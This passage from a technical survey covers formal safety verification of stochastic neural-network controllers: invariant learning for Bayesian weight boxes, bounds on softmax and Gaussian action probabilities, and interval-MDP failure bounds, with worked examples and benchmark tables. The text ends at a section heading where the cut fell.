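This box holds 79% of the weight mass, although 89% of draws are safe. The safe draws outside the box lie between 1.5 and 2.5, where the controller overshoots zero but still shrinks the state. The box misses them because it is centred on the mean and has to stop growing when its lower end reaches 0.5.

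### Learning the invariant

For the toy loop one can guess the invariant. With a real network and several state variables the shape may be complicated, so Lechner and colleagues train a second, deterministic network g to find it. The proposed invariant is the set of states where g(x) ≥ 0. The search runs in a loop:

1. A learner trains g on sampled starting states, which belong inside, and sampled unsafe states, which belong outside.
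2. A solver looks for a state x inside the proposed set from which some weights in the box lead to a next state x′ outside it. Among such pairs it looks for the one with the largest drop from g(x) to g(x′).
3. If there is none, the solver looks for a starting state that g leaves out, and then for an unsafe state that g lets in.
4. Any counterexample goes into the training data and the learner trains g again. If all three searches find nothing, the proof is complete.

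A counterexample from step 2 shows that g is wrong about x or x′, but not which. The training loss therefore multiplies a penalty for including x by a penalty for excluding x′, so training can reduce the product by correcting either one.

Lechner and colleagues also describe an optional step, called bootstrapping, that gives the learner a head start before the loop begins. The learner simulates runs from random states across the state space and labels each state by whether its run became unsafe. Some labels will be wrong because the simulations stop after a finite time. Bad labels or bad training can waste time, but they cannot produce a false proof, because the proof rests entirely on the solver's final checks.

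To find the largest ε, the algorithm starts with a small box and keeps enlarging it. Each round starts from the network g that worked for the previous box. The algorithm stops when a round fails or time runs out.

A failed search for an invariant doesn't show whether the weight set is safe. With ε = 0.6, the toy loop's box includes w = 0.4, which multiplies the state by 1.1 at every step and takes it from 0.5 past 1 in eight steps. No invariant exists, but the learner can't detect this. It may propose the interval from −0.9 to 0.9, receive the counterexample 0.89 → 0.979, widen the interval, receive another counterexample, and continue until the time limit. The published pseudocode then returns "Unsafe", but it would also do so if an invariant existed and the learner hadn't found it. Lechner and colleagues leave a method for proving weight sets unsafe to future work. One simple check is to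 simulate the loop with weights near the edges of the box. A single failing run proves the set unsafe, but if no run fails, the set could still be safe or unsafe.

### Three small benchmarks

Lechner and colleagues tested the method on three systems. The first is a larger version of the toy loop described earlier. Its two state variables start within 0.6 of zero and must stay within 1.2. The second is a pendulum that must stay upright. It starts within 30° of vertical and fails if it tilts to about 52° or swings too fast. In the third, an agent dodges an approaching intruder by moving up or down. This system has no resting state to return to, so safety can't be established by proving that it always settles down, but an invariant can still establish it.

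Every controller has one hidden layer of 16 neurons. In one version only the output layer has random weights, and in the other all layers do. The table gives the largest ε the method verified, in multiples of the weights' standard deviation σ, and the running time.

| System | Random weights | No retraining | Retraining | Retraining and bootstrapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | output layer | failed (3 s) | 1.5σ (569 s) | 2σ (760 s) |
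| Linear system | all layers | 0.2σ (3 s) | 0.5σ (6 s) | 0.5σ (96 s) |
| Pendulum | output layer | failed (2 s) | 2σ (220 s) | 2σ (40 s) |
| Pendulum | all layers | failed (2 s) | 0.2σ (1,729 s) | 1.5σ (877 s) |
| Collision avoidance | output layer | failed (2 s) | failed | 2σ (154 s) |
| Collision avoidance | all layers | failed (2 s) | failed | 1.5σ (225 s) |

Retraining on counterexamples clearly matters most. Without it, the first guess at an invariant was good enough in only one of six cases, and only for a tiny box. Collision avoidance also needed bootstrapping. Smaller differences are less reliable because each table cell contains a single result and the experiments cover only a few values of ε.

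The multiples of σ are also hard to compare between rows. A controller with a broad posterior may have a wider box at 0.5σ than one with a narrow posterior at 2σ, so the table doesn't show that the linear system is harder to control than the pendulum.

All three systems have piecewise-linear dynamics, which MILP requires. Gravity pulls a real pendulum over in proportion to the sine of its angle, but the pendulum benchmark replaces the sine wave with straight lines between its peaks and troughs. Near the upright position, the line's slope is 2/π instead of 1, so gravity tips the model over only about 64% as hard as it would a real pendulum. The proof, though valid for the model, therefore does not apply to a real pendulum.

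### How much of the posterior the box holds

A box that reaches two standard deviations either way sounds generous. For one Gaussian weight it holds 95.45% of the probability. If the weights are independent, the probability that all p of them fall inside is the product, as *Probabilistic Safety for Bayesian Neural Networks* also uses:

P(all weights inside) = 0.9545^p

The probability that a draw falls inside the box, with every weight in its interval, is 63% for 10 weights, about 1% for 100 and 6 × 10⁻²¹ for 1,000. With 1,000 weights, a typical draw has about 45 outside their intervals, so practically every draw falls outside the box.

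The same formula applies to the controllers in the experiments if their weights and biases are all independent Gaussians and each interval scales with its own weight's σ:

| Controller | Random weights and biases | Largest box | Share of draws inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system, output layer | 17 | 2σ | 45% |
| Linear system, all layers | 65 | 0.5σ | 8 × 10⁻²⁸ |
| Pendulum, output layer | 17 | 2σ | 45% |
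| Pendulum, all layers | 65 | 1.5σ | 0.009% |
| Collision avoidance, output layer | 51 | 2σ | 9% |
| Collision avoidance, all layers | 115 | 1.5σ | 7 × 10⁻⁸ |

Rejecting whole draws would be impractical for most of the controllers with random weights in every layer. A controller with 1,000 weights and a 2σ box would need more than 10²⁰ attempts to get one acceptable network. When the weights are independent, the controller can instead draw each one separately and redraw only those that fall outside the box. This takes about 1.05 attempts per weight and gives exactly the same distribution as rejecting whole draws. It fails for a posterior with correlated weights, and for one stored as a list of Hamiltonian Monte Carlo samples, where quite possibly no sample lies inside the box.

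The tiny shares in the table also make truncation seem to change the controller more than it does. Cutting a Gaussian off at 2σ leaves each weight with 88% of its original spread, so the truncated controller may well behave much like the original. At 0.5σ only 28% of the spread is left, and the fully random controller for the linear system has lost most of its randomness. Engineers who use the spread of a BNN's outputs to measure uncertainty should take it from the untruncated posterior, since truncation narrows the spread for reasons unrelated to the data.

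The proof covers the truncated controller and gives almost no information about the original. If the original draws its weights once per run, it is safe with at least the probability that the draw lands in the box, which is about 6 × 10⁻²¹ for 1,000 weights and 2σ. If it redraws them at every step, the bound shrinks with each step. In the toy loop, it falls to 0.79^10, or about 9%, after ten steps.

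The probability mass depends steeply on the box's width, however. With 1,000 weights, a box of 4σ holds 94% of the probability, against 6 × 10⁻²¹ for 2σ. Halving every standard deviation without changing the verified box would have the same effect. So the same method could give a useful guarantee for a BNN whose data determine its weights more precisely, if the solver could handle a network of that size.

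### Exploring inside the box

Reinforcement learning needs random actions to discover better ones than its current best, but on a real machine they can do damage. Lechner and colleagues sketch a way to use the safe box during training. The algorithm starts with a safe controller, finds a safe ε for it, and collects experience using only weights inside the box. It then updates the mean weights, clipping each one so that it moves by at most ε. The new means lie inside the old box, so the network that uses exactly those means is safe without further proof. Random exploration around them requires a new box and therefore a new invariant.

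The paper includes no experiment on this, and it could be slow. Each search took 225 seconds for the fully random collision-avoidance controller, and at that rate 1,000 updates would take about two and a half days. Starting each search from the previous invariant should shorten that, but nobody has reported by how much.

*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) tests a related idea on ordinary networks. It computes one certified box around a safe policy's weights, with a separate half-width for each weight, and clips every later update to that box while the policy learns a second task. In a small grid world where the agent crosses a frozen lake with holes, only 10% of runs on the first map were safe after unrestricted training on a second map. With clipping, all of them were safe, and the agent learned the second map just as well.

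In a finite grid world, they can list every state with a dangerous action and require the policy to choose a safe action there, so they don't need to search for an invariant. They assume that the agent always takes its highest-scoring action. The box protects against changes during training, but the guarantee doesn't hold if the agent samples its actions.

### Other shapes and other systems

Lechner and colleagues acknowledge that a box with equal sides around the means is restrictive. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) search for the largest certified region around a trained classifier's weights. They allow each weight its own interval, which need not be symmetric, and also consider slanted boxes called zonotopes. In the toy loop, an asymmetric interval from 0.5 to 2.5 would include all the safe draws that the symmetric box misses.

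Their work has no feedback loop, but two of their findings probably matter for controllers too. Uncertainty in the early layers widens the output bounds the most, so the certified intervals there can shrink until the weights are almost fixed. The optimiser also kept gaining volume by widening the intervals of weights that hardly affect the output, so the largest region wasn't the most useful one.

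As of December 2026, the only direct successor for BNN controllers appears to be Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2023), *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Systems with Bayesian Neural Network Controllers*. They treat continuous-time systems with polynomial dynamics, so they don't have to approximate curves with straight lines. They also build the safe weight set from many small boxes.

The method has two phases. The first replaces the network at the mean weights with a polynomial p(x) that gives nearly the same commands, then searches for the largest γ such that the system stays safe whenever the command is within γ of p(x). The proof uses a barrier certificate, a function of the state that is non-negative at every starting state, negative at every unsafe state, and rising along the run wherever it equals zero. The function therefore never becomes negative during a run, so no run reaches an unsafe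 state. In the second phase, the algorithm draws weight vectors from the posterior and tests a small neighbourhood around each. If every network in the neighbourhood keeps its commands within γ of p(x) throughout the domain, the algorithm adds the neighbourhood to the safe set.

Only the first phase uses the physics, so adding another neighbourhood requires no new certificate. However, every accepted network has to behave like the mean network. If the mean network steers left around an obstacle, the method rejects a network that steers right, even if it does so safely.

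Zeng and colleagues report larger boxes than Lechner and colleagues on linear benchmarks. On nonlinear tasks, their safe sets held up to 95% of the posterior's probability, even for a system with seven state variables. That is far more than the shares calculated above, though part of the difference may come from narrower posteriors. The older method reuses the learned invariant as a starting point but has to repeat the solver's checks for each new ε, so Zeng and colleagues are only partly right to criticise it for being unable to reuse results for small boxes when it moves to larger ones.

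Their guarantee is narrower in one respect. It covers weights that stay fixed or change smoothly over time, but not weights that are redrawn at every step.

Exact solvers remain a bottleneck for the original method, and work on deterministic controllers has been moving away from them. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), a tutorial on a widely used verifier, still teaches the loop of proposing a certificate, finding counterexamples and retraining, but it uses fast linear bounds where Lechner and colleagues used MILP. The same substitution looks possible for interval weights, though it would cause some false alarms.

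Neither method for BNN controllers allows for environmental noise. In the talk *Closed-loop Safety of Bayesian Neural Networks and Stochastic Control Systems*, Lechner (2022) listed combining a random controller with a random system as future work. The existing scheme could handle bounded noise by requiring the third condition on the invariant to hold for every possible noise value as well as every permitted weight. It could not handle Gaussian noise, which can push the state any distance in a single step, so no bounded set is an invariant even when the controller's weights are truncated.

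## Bounding softmax and Gaussian action choices

A BNN controller with truncated weights can be surely safe because every draw comes from a bounded box. Softmax and Gaussian policies have no such box, so ordinary reachability analysis does not work for them, since it propagates bounds through the whole loop, step by step, to enclose every possible state, however unlikely.

The cart-pole policy with logits of 2 and 0 may push either way, so the reachable set has to include the results of both pushes. The same is true at every later step, whatever the logits are, so after ten steps the set covers all 1,024 sequences of pushes, including ten in a row in the wrong direction. A well-trained policy and an untrained one therefore get the same reachable set, and the proof succeeds only if no sequence of pushes could topple the pole. A Gaussian policy is even worse, because a single step of the toy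 loop could end at any real number.

An earlier tool described by Gross and Spieker analyses only the most likely action in each state. Its result holds for a deterministic policy, so it doesn't apply to a controller that samples its actions. Gross and Spieker instead keep every action with positive probability. To do the same for a whole region of states, a verifier needs bounds on those probabilities.

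### From logits to probabilities

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by e^{z_j} gives

p_j = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠j} e^{z_i − z_j})

Raising z_j shrinks every term of the sum, so p_j goes up. Raising any other logit makes p_j go down. Suppose a verifier has shown that each logit z_i stays between l_i and u_i throughout the region. Then p_j is highest with its own logit at the maximum and the others at their minimum, and lowest the other way round:

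e^{l_j} / (e^{l_j} + Σ_{i≠j} e^{u_i}) ≤ p_j ≤ e^{u_j} / (e^{u_j} + Σ_{i≠j} e^{l_i})

If two actions have logits in [1, 2] and [0, 0.5], the first action's probability is at least e¹/(e¹ + e^0.5) ≈ 0.62 and at most e²/(e² + e⁰) ≈ 0.88.

Bacci and Parker print a different upper bound, with 1 − l_i in place of l_i for the other actions. In the example, this makes the second logit 1 and gives a bound of 0.73, but the policy picks the first action with probability 0.88 when the logits are 2 and 0. The printed formula doesn't follow from monotonicity, and it is guaranteed to be an upper bound only if every l_i is at least 0.5. It is probably a mistake in the write-up. Their theorem about failure probabilities holds for any valid bounds, so the correction doesn't affect it. The numbers they report are sound only if their software used the correct formula.

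### Logits that move together

The interval from 0.62 to 0.88 comes from letting the two logits vary independently, although both depend on the same state. Suppose that, across the region, z_1 = 1 + t and z_2 = 0.5t, where t runs from 0 to 1. Each logit then covers the same interval as in the example, but their difference only runs from 1 to 1.5. The true probability therefore lies between 0.73 and 0.82, an interval about a third as wide.

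The solution is to bound the differences z_i − z_j directly. Wei, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Convex Bounds on the Softmax Function with Applications to Robustness Verification*, write their basic bounds in terms of these differences and point out that they can be tighter than the separate intervals imply. For policies, this takes little extra computation. Bacci and Parker find the limits of k logits by solving 2k mixed-integer programs. A difference of logits is also linear in the last layer's inputs, so the same encoding can maximise and minimise it, which takes k(k − 1) programs for all pairs. Two actions need two programs instead of four, and three actions need six with either method. With two actions the result is also exact, because the probability depends only on the difference.

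With three or more actions, some slack remains because z_2 − z_1 and z_3 − z_1 may peak in different states. Wei and colleagues reduce it by using bounds that vary with the logits instead of constants. One of their lower bounds replaces each exponential in the denominator with the straight line between its endpoints. The line lies above the exponential, so the resulting probability is never too high. If the solver also has constraints linking the logits to the input, it can discard combinations of logits that no input produces. On a mid-sized image classifier, tangent planes to their best bounds let a verifier certify 71.6% of test images under moderate disturbance, compared with 30.0% for the older linear bounds.

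Bounding the probabilities separately causes a second loss. Suppose three actions lead to failure with probabilities 1, 0.5 and 0, and each logit lies in [0, 1]. Each action's probability then lies between 0.155 and 0.576. The worst distribution these intervals allow is (0.576, 0.269, 0.155), which gives a failure probability of 0.710. But the first action reaches 0.576 only when both other logits are 0, which gives the other two actions a probability of 0.212 each. The true worst-case failure probability is 0.682.

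Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi's *Vertex-Softmax* (2026) shows how to find that worst case exactly for any number of actions. They prove that a weighted sum of softmax outputs takes its extreme values at corners of the box of possible logits. To find the worst case, one sorts the actions by harmfulness, sets the logits of those above a cutoff to their maximum and the rest to their minimum, and tries every cutoff. For k actions, this means checking k + 1 corners instead of 2^k. They also prove that no method can give a tighter bound using only the separate logit intervals.

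Their setting is attention, the part of a transformer network that uses softmax to weigh its inputs against one another. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) also deals with attention, and reports bounds typically 4 to 20 times tighter than those of linear bound propagation. An attention layer may apply softmax to hundreds of scores at once, whereas Bacci and Parker's policies choose between two or three actions, so tighter softmax bounds help them less. Using smaller regions probably helps them more. Bacci and Parker keep splitting a region until each action's probability varies within it by at most a set threshold, between 0.1 and 0.5 in their experiments. Turning these one-step intervals into a bound for a whole run takes a further construction.

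### Cutting off the tails of a Gaussian

A Gaussian policy has infinitely many actions, and the simplest way to handle them is to ignore the extreme ones and pay for doing so. For the policy u = μ(x) + σ(x)·z, choose a cut-off c and prove that the loop is safe as long as every z stays between −c and c. Then

Pr[failure within N steps] ≤ Pr[some |z| exceeds c within N steps]

The controller is unchanged, unlike one with truncated weights, so it can still draw extreme values. The proof counts each of these values as a failure.

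| Cut-off | One draw outside | 1,000 steps, one actuator | 1,000 steps, ten actuators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3σ | 0.0027 | 0.93 | over 0.999 |
| 4σ | 0.000063 | 0.061 | 0.47 |
| 5σ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.00057 | 0.0057 |
| 6σ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁹ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁵ |

Moving the cut-off from 4σ to 6σ makes the range of actions 50% wider and reduces the probability of an action falling outside it by a factor of about 30,000. The best choice is therefore the widest cut-off at which the safety proof still succeeds.

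With a Gaussian policy of mean −x and standard deviation 0.1, the toy loop becomes x_{k+1} = 0.5·x_k + 0.1·z_k. If |x_k| < 1 and |z_k| ≤ 5, then |x_{k+1}| < 1, so the interval (−1, 1) is invariant under the cut-off policy. For the full Gaussian policy, the failure probability over 1,000 steps is at most 0.00057.

The true failure probability, starting from zero, is below 10⁻¹⁴. A 5σ draw near zero only moves the state to about 0.5, from where it shrinks again, but the proof counts the whole run as a failure. The failure probability added this way grows with the horizon. No refinement can remove that growth entirely, because a draw of 15 or more takes this loop past 1 from any safe state. Such a draw will eventually occur, so the loop fails with probability 1 over unlimited time.

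The probability of the discarded actions depends only on z, so it stays the same when the mean and spread vary with the state, but the range of remaining actions changes. If μ lies between μ_lo and μ_hi across a region and σ never exceeds σ_hi, the remaining actions lie between μ_lo − c·σ_hi and μ_hi + c·σ_hi. Networks often output the logarithm of σ. Since the exponential is increasing, exponentiating the endpoints of an interval for log σ gives an interval for σ.

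Training code sometimes limits the mean or σ, which provides intervals without extra computation. *Entropy Regularizing Activation* (Kang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) keeps σ within a preset range, and *FastDSAC* (2026), on humanoid robots, does the same for the mean. These limits hold in every state, so they are usually much wider than the intervals bound propagation finds for a small region.

Separate intervals for μ and σ ignore how the action depends on the state, as separate bounds did in the toy loop. It is better to treat z as another network input, limited to [−c, c], and bound the physics and the controller together as one expression in x and z. If σ is constant, the action is linear in z, so including z adds no error, but if σ depends on the state, the product σ(x)·z needs its own bounds.

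### Dividing the actions into cells

A finer method divides the actions into cells and works out the probability of each. For a cell from a to b, and with Φ the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal, that probability is

Φ((b − μ)/σ) − Φ((a − μ)/σ)

*Formal Abstraction of General Stochastic Systems via Noise Partitioning* (2023) partitions environmental noise into cells, and the same calculation works for random actions. For each cell, the verifier computes a set containing all the next states that its actions can lead to. The upper bound on the probability of landing in a target region is the total probability of the cells whose sets overlap the target. The lower bound counts only the cells whose sets lie entirely inside it. Cutting off the tails is the crudest version of this method, since it uses one cell in the middle and does not analyze the rest. With more cells, the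 verifier correctly treats a 5σ draw near zero as a jump to about 0.5.

When the mean varies across a region, each cell's probability lies in an interval. Jiang, Zhao and Coogan (2022), in *Safe Learning for Uncertainty-Aware Planning via Interval MDP Abstraction*, prove that if the noise is symmetric with a single peak, this probability is lowest when the mean is as far as possible from the cell's centre and highest when it is as near as possible. Evaluating the formula at these two means therefore gives the interval.

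The probability is harder to bound when the spread varies. If the mean lies inside the cell, the probability of landing in the cell always falls as the spread grows. If the mean lies outside, the probability first rises and then falls. With the mean at 0 and a cell from 1 to 2, the probability is 0.023 for σ = 0.5, 0.161 for σ = 1.47 and 0.093 for σ = 4. The formula in *Scalable control synthesis for stochastic systems via structural IMDP abstractions* (2024) uses only the smallest and largest variance, so for σ between 0.5 and 4 it gives a maximum of 0.093, which is not a sound upper bound. This problem does not arise if the variance is constant, but many neural policies compute σ from the state.

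The repair is easy. Let a′ and b′ be the distances from the nearest possible mean to the near and far edges of the cell. The probability peaks at

σ² = (b′² − a′²) / (2·ln(b′/a′))

so the verifier checks this value too whenever it falls inside the permitted range. The lower bound needs no repair, because a curve that rises and then falls has its minimum at one end.

The number of cells is the main limit. Twenty cells for each of six actuators make 64 million combinations. If the policy draws each actuator's noise independently, the verifier can bound the probability of a combination by multiplying six one-dimensional intervals, but it still has to compute where each combination leads. The product is also looser than necessary, because each factor may take its worst value in a different state.

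### Clipping and squashing

No motor delivers unlimited torque. Something between the policy and the machine therefore limits the command, and a verifier has to model how.

Clipping replaces any command beyond a limit with the limit itself. *Clipped Action Policy Gradient* (Fujita and Maeda, 2018) gives the resulting distribution, which keeps the original density between the limits and places the probability beyond each limit exactly on that limit. If the limits are ±1, the mean is 0.8 and σ is 0.3, the controller gives a command of exactly 1 with probability 0.25, which a verifier that integrated only the density would miss. The probability at the limits can be large in practice, too. In a small test in *Symmetric Behavior Regularized Policy Optimization* (2025), Gaussians fitted to good actions near a limit put 3.3% or 18.8% of their probability outside the permitted range, depending on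 the fitting method.

Squashing passes the raw sample through a smooth function such as tanh, which maps every real number to a value strictly between −1 and 1. The resulting distribution has no point masses. Because tanh is increasing, the command falls between a and b exactly when the raw sample falls between artanh(a) and artanh(b), so the cell formula applies with these values as the edges.

Both kinds of policy are in current use. *A Unified Dynamics Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Classical Control* (2026), about an underwater vehicle, prefers tanh because clipping gives the learner no gradient once a sample passes the limit. *FastDSAC* avoids tanh because its gradients fade near the limits. The verifier has to check the code that runs on the machine to see which kind it uses.

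Both methods bound the set of next states, but they do little to establish sure safety because the whole actuator range remains possible. In the clipping example, a full command in the opposite direction has a probability of about one in a billion, yet reachability analysis treats it the same as the mean. In the toy loop, if every command between −0.4 and 0.4 is possible, a run of small pushes in the same direction can take the state from zero past 1, because the physics increases every error by half at each step. Tighter limits only delay this, and they also weaken the controller. With commands limited to 0.4 in either direction, a state beyond 0.8 keeps growing even under the strongest correction. The benefit of clipping and squashing for a verifier is a finite range to divide into cells, with no tail probability left to account for.

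### Truncated and Beta policies

An engineer can also truncate the Gaussian, as Lechner and colleagues do with weights. Truncation scales up the density inside the limits, whereas clipping moves the probability outside the limits onto the limits themselves. With a mean of 0.8, σ = 0.3 and limits of ±1, a command above 0.9 has probability 0.37 under clipping and 0.16 under truncation, so a bound for one controller may not hold for the other.

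The Beta distribution is defined on a bounded interval. Chou, Maturana and Scherer (2017), in *Improving Stochastic Policy Gradients in Continuous Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, proposed it because physical limits bias the training of Gaussian policies. However, according to *Trajectory Planning with Deep Reinforcement Learning in High-Level Action Spaces* (2021), a Beta policy must become almost deterministic to choose near-limit actions with high probability. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that the Beta distribution is numerically delicate near the edges of the interval and notes that squashed Gaussians remain common.

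A Beta policy is no harder to verify than a Gaussian one. The network outputs two shape parameters. Raising the first shifts probability towards the upper limit, and raising the second shifts it towards the lower limit. The extreme combinations of the two parameters therefore bound the probability of a command below any given value. Subtracting these bounds gives a sound, if loose, interval for the probability that the command falls in each cell.

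With fixed limits, though, truncated and Beta policies can still choose any command in the actuator range. Sure safety becomes realistic once the limits depend on the state. In the toy loop, with commands between −0.4 and 0.4, we can permit only those that keep the next state within 0.7 of zero. At x = 0 every command qualifies, while at x = 0.7 only those between −0.4 and −0.35 do. Every state between −0.7 and 0.7 has at least one permitted command, so a controller that samples only from permitted commands keeps the state in that interval. The controller is therefore surely safe for unlimited time, even though it acts at random and whatever the network has learned.

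Stolz, Eichelbeck and Althoff (2025), in *Improving Stochastic Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning via Truncated Distributions*, train such policies. They compute a safe set of actions for each state by reachability analysis of the physics and truncate the policy's Gaussian to it. The training also has to account for the truncation. When the learning algorithm used the formulas for the original Gaussian, it failed to learn either of two obstacle-avoidance tasks, while versions with exact or approximate truncated formulas learned both. On the third task, stabilising a quadrotor, one version with the original formulas did slightly better than the approximations.

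Rejection sampling can again take very long if the safe set holds very little of the Gaussian's probability. Stolz and colleagues switch to a random walk inside the set after a set number of failed attempts. Every sample is still safe, but a finite walk only approximates the truncated Gaussian, so a probability bound calculated from the exact formula isn't guaranteed to hold for the walk's samples.

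*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (2025) moves an unsafe sample to the boundary of the safe set instead. This is clipping with state-dependent limits, and it also puts positive probability on the boundary. The counterpart for softmax policies is action masking, which gives forbidden actions a probability of zero and rescales the rest. *Excluding the Irrelevant* (2024) notes that most work on masking concerns discrete actions. The logit bounds still apply to the remaining actions, as long as the verifier splits any region in which the set of permitted actions changes.

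All these schemes replace a proof about the network with a proof about the safe sets, which requires finding a region where a safe action always exists. Stolz and colleagues assume that such a region exists for their benchmarks.

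## Failure bounds for policies that sample from a few actions

Bacci and Parker combine one-step bounds on softmax outputs into an upper bound on the probability that a controller fails within k steps. The state space is continuous, so they group states into regions and compute the bound over those regions.

### Why the model needs intervals

Grouping states was simpler in Bacci and Parker's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Guarantees for Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning*, which studied deterministic controllers with faulty hardware. Bacci's thesis, *Formal Verification of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021), describes the fault they tested: with probability 0.2, the machine carries out an action twice by mistake. This probability is the same in every state, so a model can group many states into one region and still give each fault an exact probability.

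Under a softmax policy, probabilities can vary within a region of states. For example, where a paddle can only just reach a ball, the probability of a hit might rise from 0.1 to 0.9 within one region. A single number would be wrong for most states in that region, and an average would be unsound because a run may pass through the worst ones. Bacci and Parker therefore label each transition with an interval of probabilities.

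The result is an interval Markov decision process (IMDP), a finite model with three ingredients:

- abstract states, each of which is a region of the original state space;
- a list of choices in each region, one for every part into which the verifier has divided it;
- for each choice and each successor region, an interval that contains the transition probability.

A region counts as a failure if it contains even one failure state. If several actions lead from a part to the same successor, the verifier adds their lower bounds and, separately, their upper bounds to get the interval.

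Let W_k(r) be the worst-case probability of failure from region r with k steps left. It is 1 if r is a failure region. Otherwise W_0(r) = 0, and for k ≥ 1

W_k(r) = max over parts j, max over permitted p, of Σ p(r′)·W_{k−1}(r′)

where p ranges over all probability distributions that respect the intervals for part j. Bacci and Parker's theorem is that, for every state s in r,

Pr[failure within k steps from s] ≤ W_k(r)

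The proof is by induction on k. The true state lies in one of the parts. The policy's true action probabilities lie within that part's intervals and sum to 1, so they are among the distributions over which the maximum is taken. Each action takes the system to a state inside the successor region, and by the induction hypothesis W_{k−1} is at least the failure probability from that state. The maximum is at least the value at the true probabilities, so the bound also holds for k.

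The printed proof sets every transition probability to the upper end of its interval. These upper ends can add up to more than 1, so they don't always form a valid probability distribution. Using the policy's true probabilities instead fixes the proof without changing the theorem.

Bacci and Parker point out that taking the smallest permitted probabilities does not give a lower bound on the probability of failure. A region that touches the failure set counts as failed, even if the system never enters the part that touches it.

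### Two steps by hand

Suppose a robot moves along a raised walkway. The model has three regions: the middle of the walkway, its edge, and the drop beside it. A verifier has found these intervals for where the robot will be after one step:

| From | Middle | Edge | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle | 0.7 to 0.9 | 0.1 to 0.3 | 0 |
| Edge | 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.2 to 0.5 | 0.05 to 0.2 |

*A Unifying Perspective for Safety of Stochastic Systems* (2023) explains that sorting the successors by danger is enough to find the worst permitted distribution, so no optimisation software is needed. Each successor first gets the lower end of its probability interval. The remaining probability then goes to the most dangerous successor, up to the upper end of its interval, then to the next most dangerous, and so on until none is left.

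With one step left, the robot can fall only from the edge, and it does so with probability at most 0.2. So W_1 is 0.2 for the edge and 0 for the middle.

With two steps left, start at the edge. The lower ends add up to 0.65, which leaves 0.35 to hand out. The drop takes 0.15 and reaches its limit of 0.2. The edge takes the other 0.2 and rises to 0.4, and the middle stays at 0.4. Therefore

W_2(edge) = 0.2 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.28

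From the middle, the worst case is W_2(middle) = 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. Setting every probability to its upper bound would have given 0.30 for the edge, but those probabilities add up to 1.4 instead of 1.

The true probabilities may be much lower than the bounds. If the robot actually steps from the middle to the edge with probability 0.15 and falls from there with probability 0.1, its failure probability from the middle is 0.015, a quarter of the bound.

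### Building the regions

The verifier starts from the region of initial states. It divides the region into parts, bounds the action probabilities in each part, and computes where each action leads. It then repeats this for every successor region, unfolding the model for k steps.

The regions are template polyhedra, shapes whose faces may point only in directions fixed in advance. Rectangles limit each variable separately, and octagons also limit sums and differences of pairs of variables. If two variables are always equal and run from 0 to 1, the tightest rectangle is the unit square, while the tightest octagon is its diagonal. Bacci and Parker also tried directions chosen to follow the boundaries where the policy changes its preferred action.

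Mixed-integer programs bound the logits, as before, and similar programs find how far the successor states extend in each direction of the template. If the physics is nonlinear, the verifier cuts the part into small intervals and replaces the curve in each with linear bounds.

Let φ be the threshold for how much an action's probability may vary within a part. Solving the programs for every candidate part would take a long time, so the verifier first evaluates the network at 1,000 random points. If the probabilities at those points already differ by more than φ, it divides the part immediately. To choose the cut, it sorts the points along each template direction and finds the place that best separates high probabilities from low ones, measured by cross-entropy. A minimum width prevents uselessly thin slices. An unlucky sample can waste time but can't make the result unsound, because the random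 points affect only where the cuts fall and the bounds come from the programs.

To keep the model smaller, the verifier can replace a new region with an older one that entirely contains it. This merging is sound because the older region's bound holds for every state in it, but it can make the result much looser.

The method assumes deterministic physics, so the state and action together determine the next state. Bacci and Parker left out other randomness to focus on the policy. This also means each state has at most one successor per action, so the recursion needs only a short sum. They expect random faults with a few possible outcomes would be easy to add. Gaussian noise, however, would give every state infinitely many successors.

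### Three controllers

Bacci and Parker trained their policies with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. Each network has two hidden layers, with 32 neurons per layer for the bouncing ball and 64 for the other tasks.

In the ball task, the controller either hits the ball downwards with a paddle or does nothing, and it fails if the ball stops bouncing. The 20-step bounds mentioned earlier, 0 with octagons and 0.63 with rectangles, were computed with merging for a wide range of starting heights and speeds. Without merging, the bound with rectangles was 0.006, but the run took 91 minutes instead of 30.

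Bacci traces the 0.63 to a few very large rectangles that contained most of the other regions and overlapped the failure set. The verifier divides a region only when the action probabilities vary too much within it, and they varied little within these rectangles. A region can therefore remain undivided even if it contains both safe states and states that lead to failure.

The bound of 0 is mostly due to the ball's dynamics rather than the policy's training. Softmax gives both actions a positive probability in every state, so the failure probability would be above 0 if any sequence of 20 hits and pauses could stop the ball. A bound of 0 therefore means that no such sequence exists, and an untrained softmax policy would have been just as safe over those 20 steps.

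The cruise-control task is more informative. The controlled car follows another that drives at a constant 28 metres per second, and at each step the controller accelerates or brakes at 1 metre per second squared. The cars start 3 to 10 metres apart, with the controlled car moving at 26 to 32 metres per second. The run fails if the controlled car overtakes the one in front, which would mean a collision. The table gives the bound on the probability of failure within seven steps and the running time in minutes.

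| Shape | φ = 0.5, merged | φ = 0.5, not merged | φ = 0.33, merged | φ = 0.33, not merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rectangles | 0.62 (29) | 0.17 (64) | 0.084 (85) | 0.040 (176) |
| Octagons | 0.12 (30) | 0.12 (52) | 0.078 (60) | 0.031 (152) |
| Custom directions | 0.53 (34) | 0.16 (48) | 0.47 (70) | 0.038 (113) |

If all twelve runs analysed the same trained policy, as the comparison implies, then all twelve bounds hold for it and only the smallest matters. The probability of failure from the worst starting state is therefore at most 0.031. The twentyfold gap between that and 0.62 comes entirely from the verifier's settings. Even 0.031 may be far above the true probability, but Bacci and Parker report no simulated failure rate to compare it with.

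The third task is an upright pendulum that the policy can push left, push right or leave alone. The pendulum starts almost upright and almost at rest. Rectangles with φ = 0.5 gave a failure bound of 0.057 over six steps in about 70 minutes, with or without merging.

### What grows with the horizon

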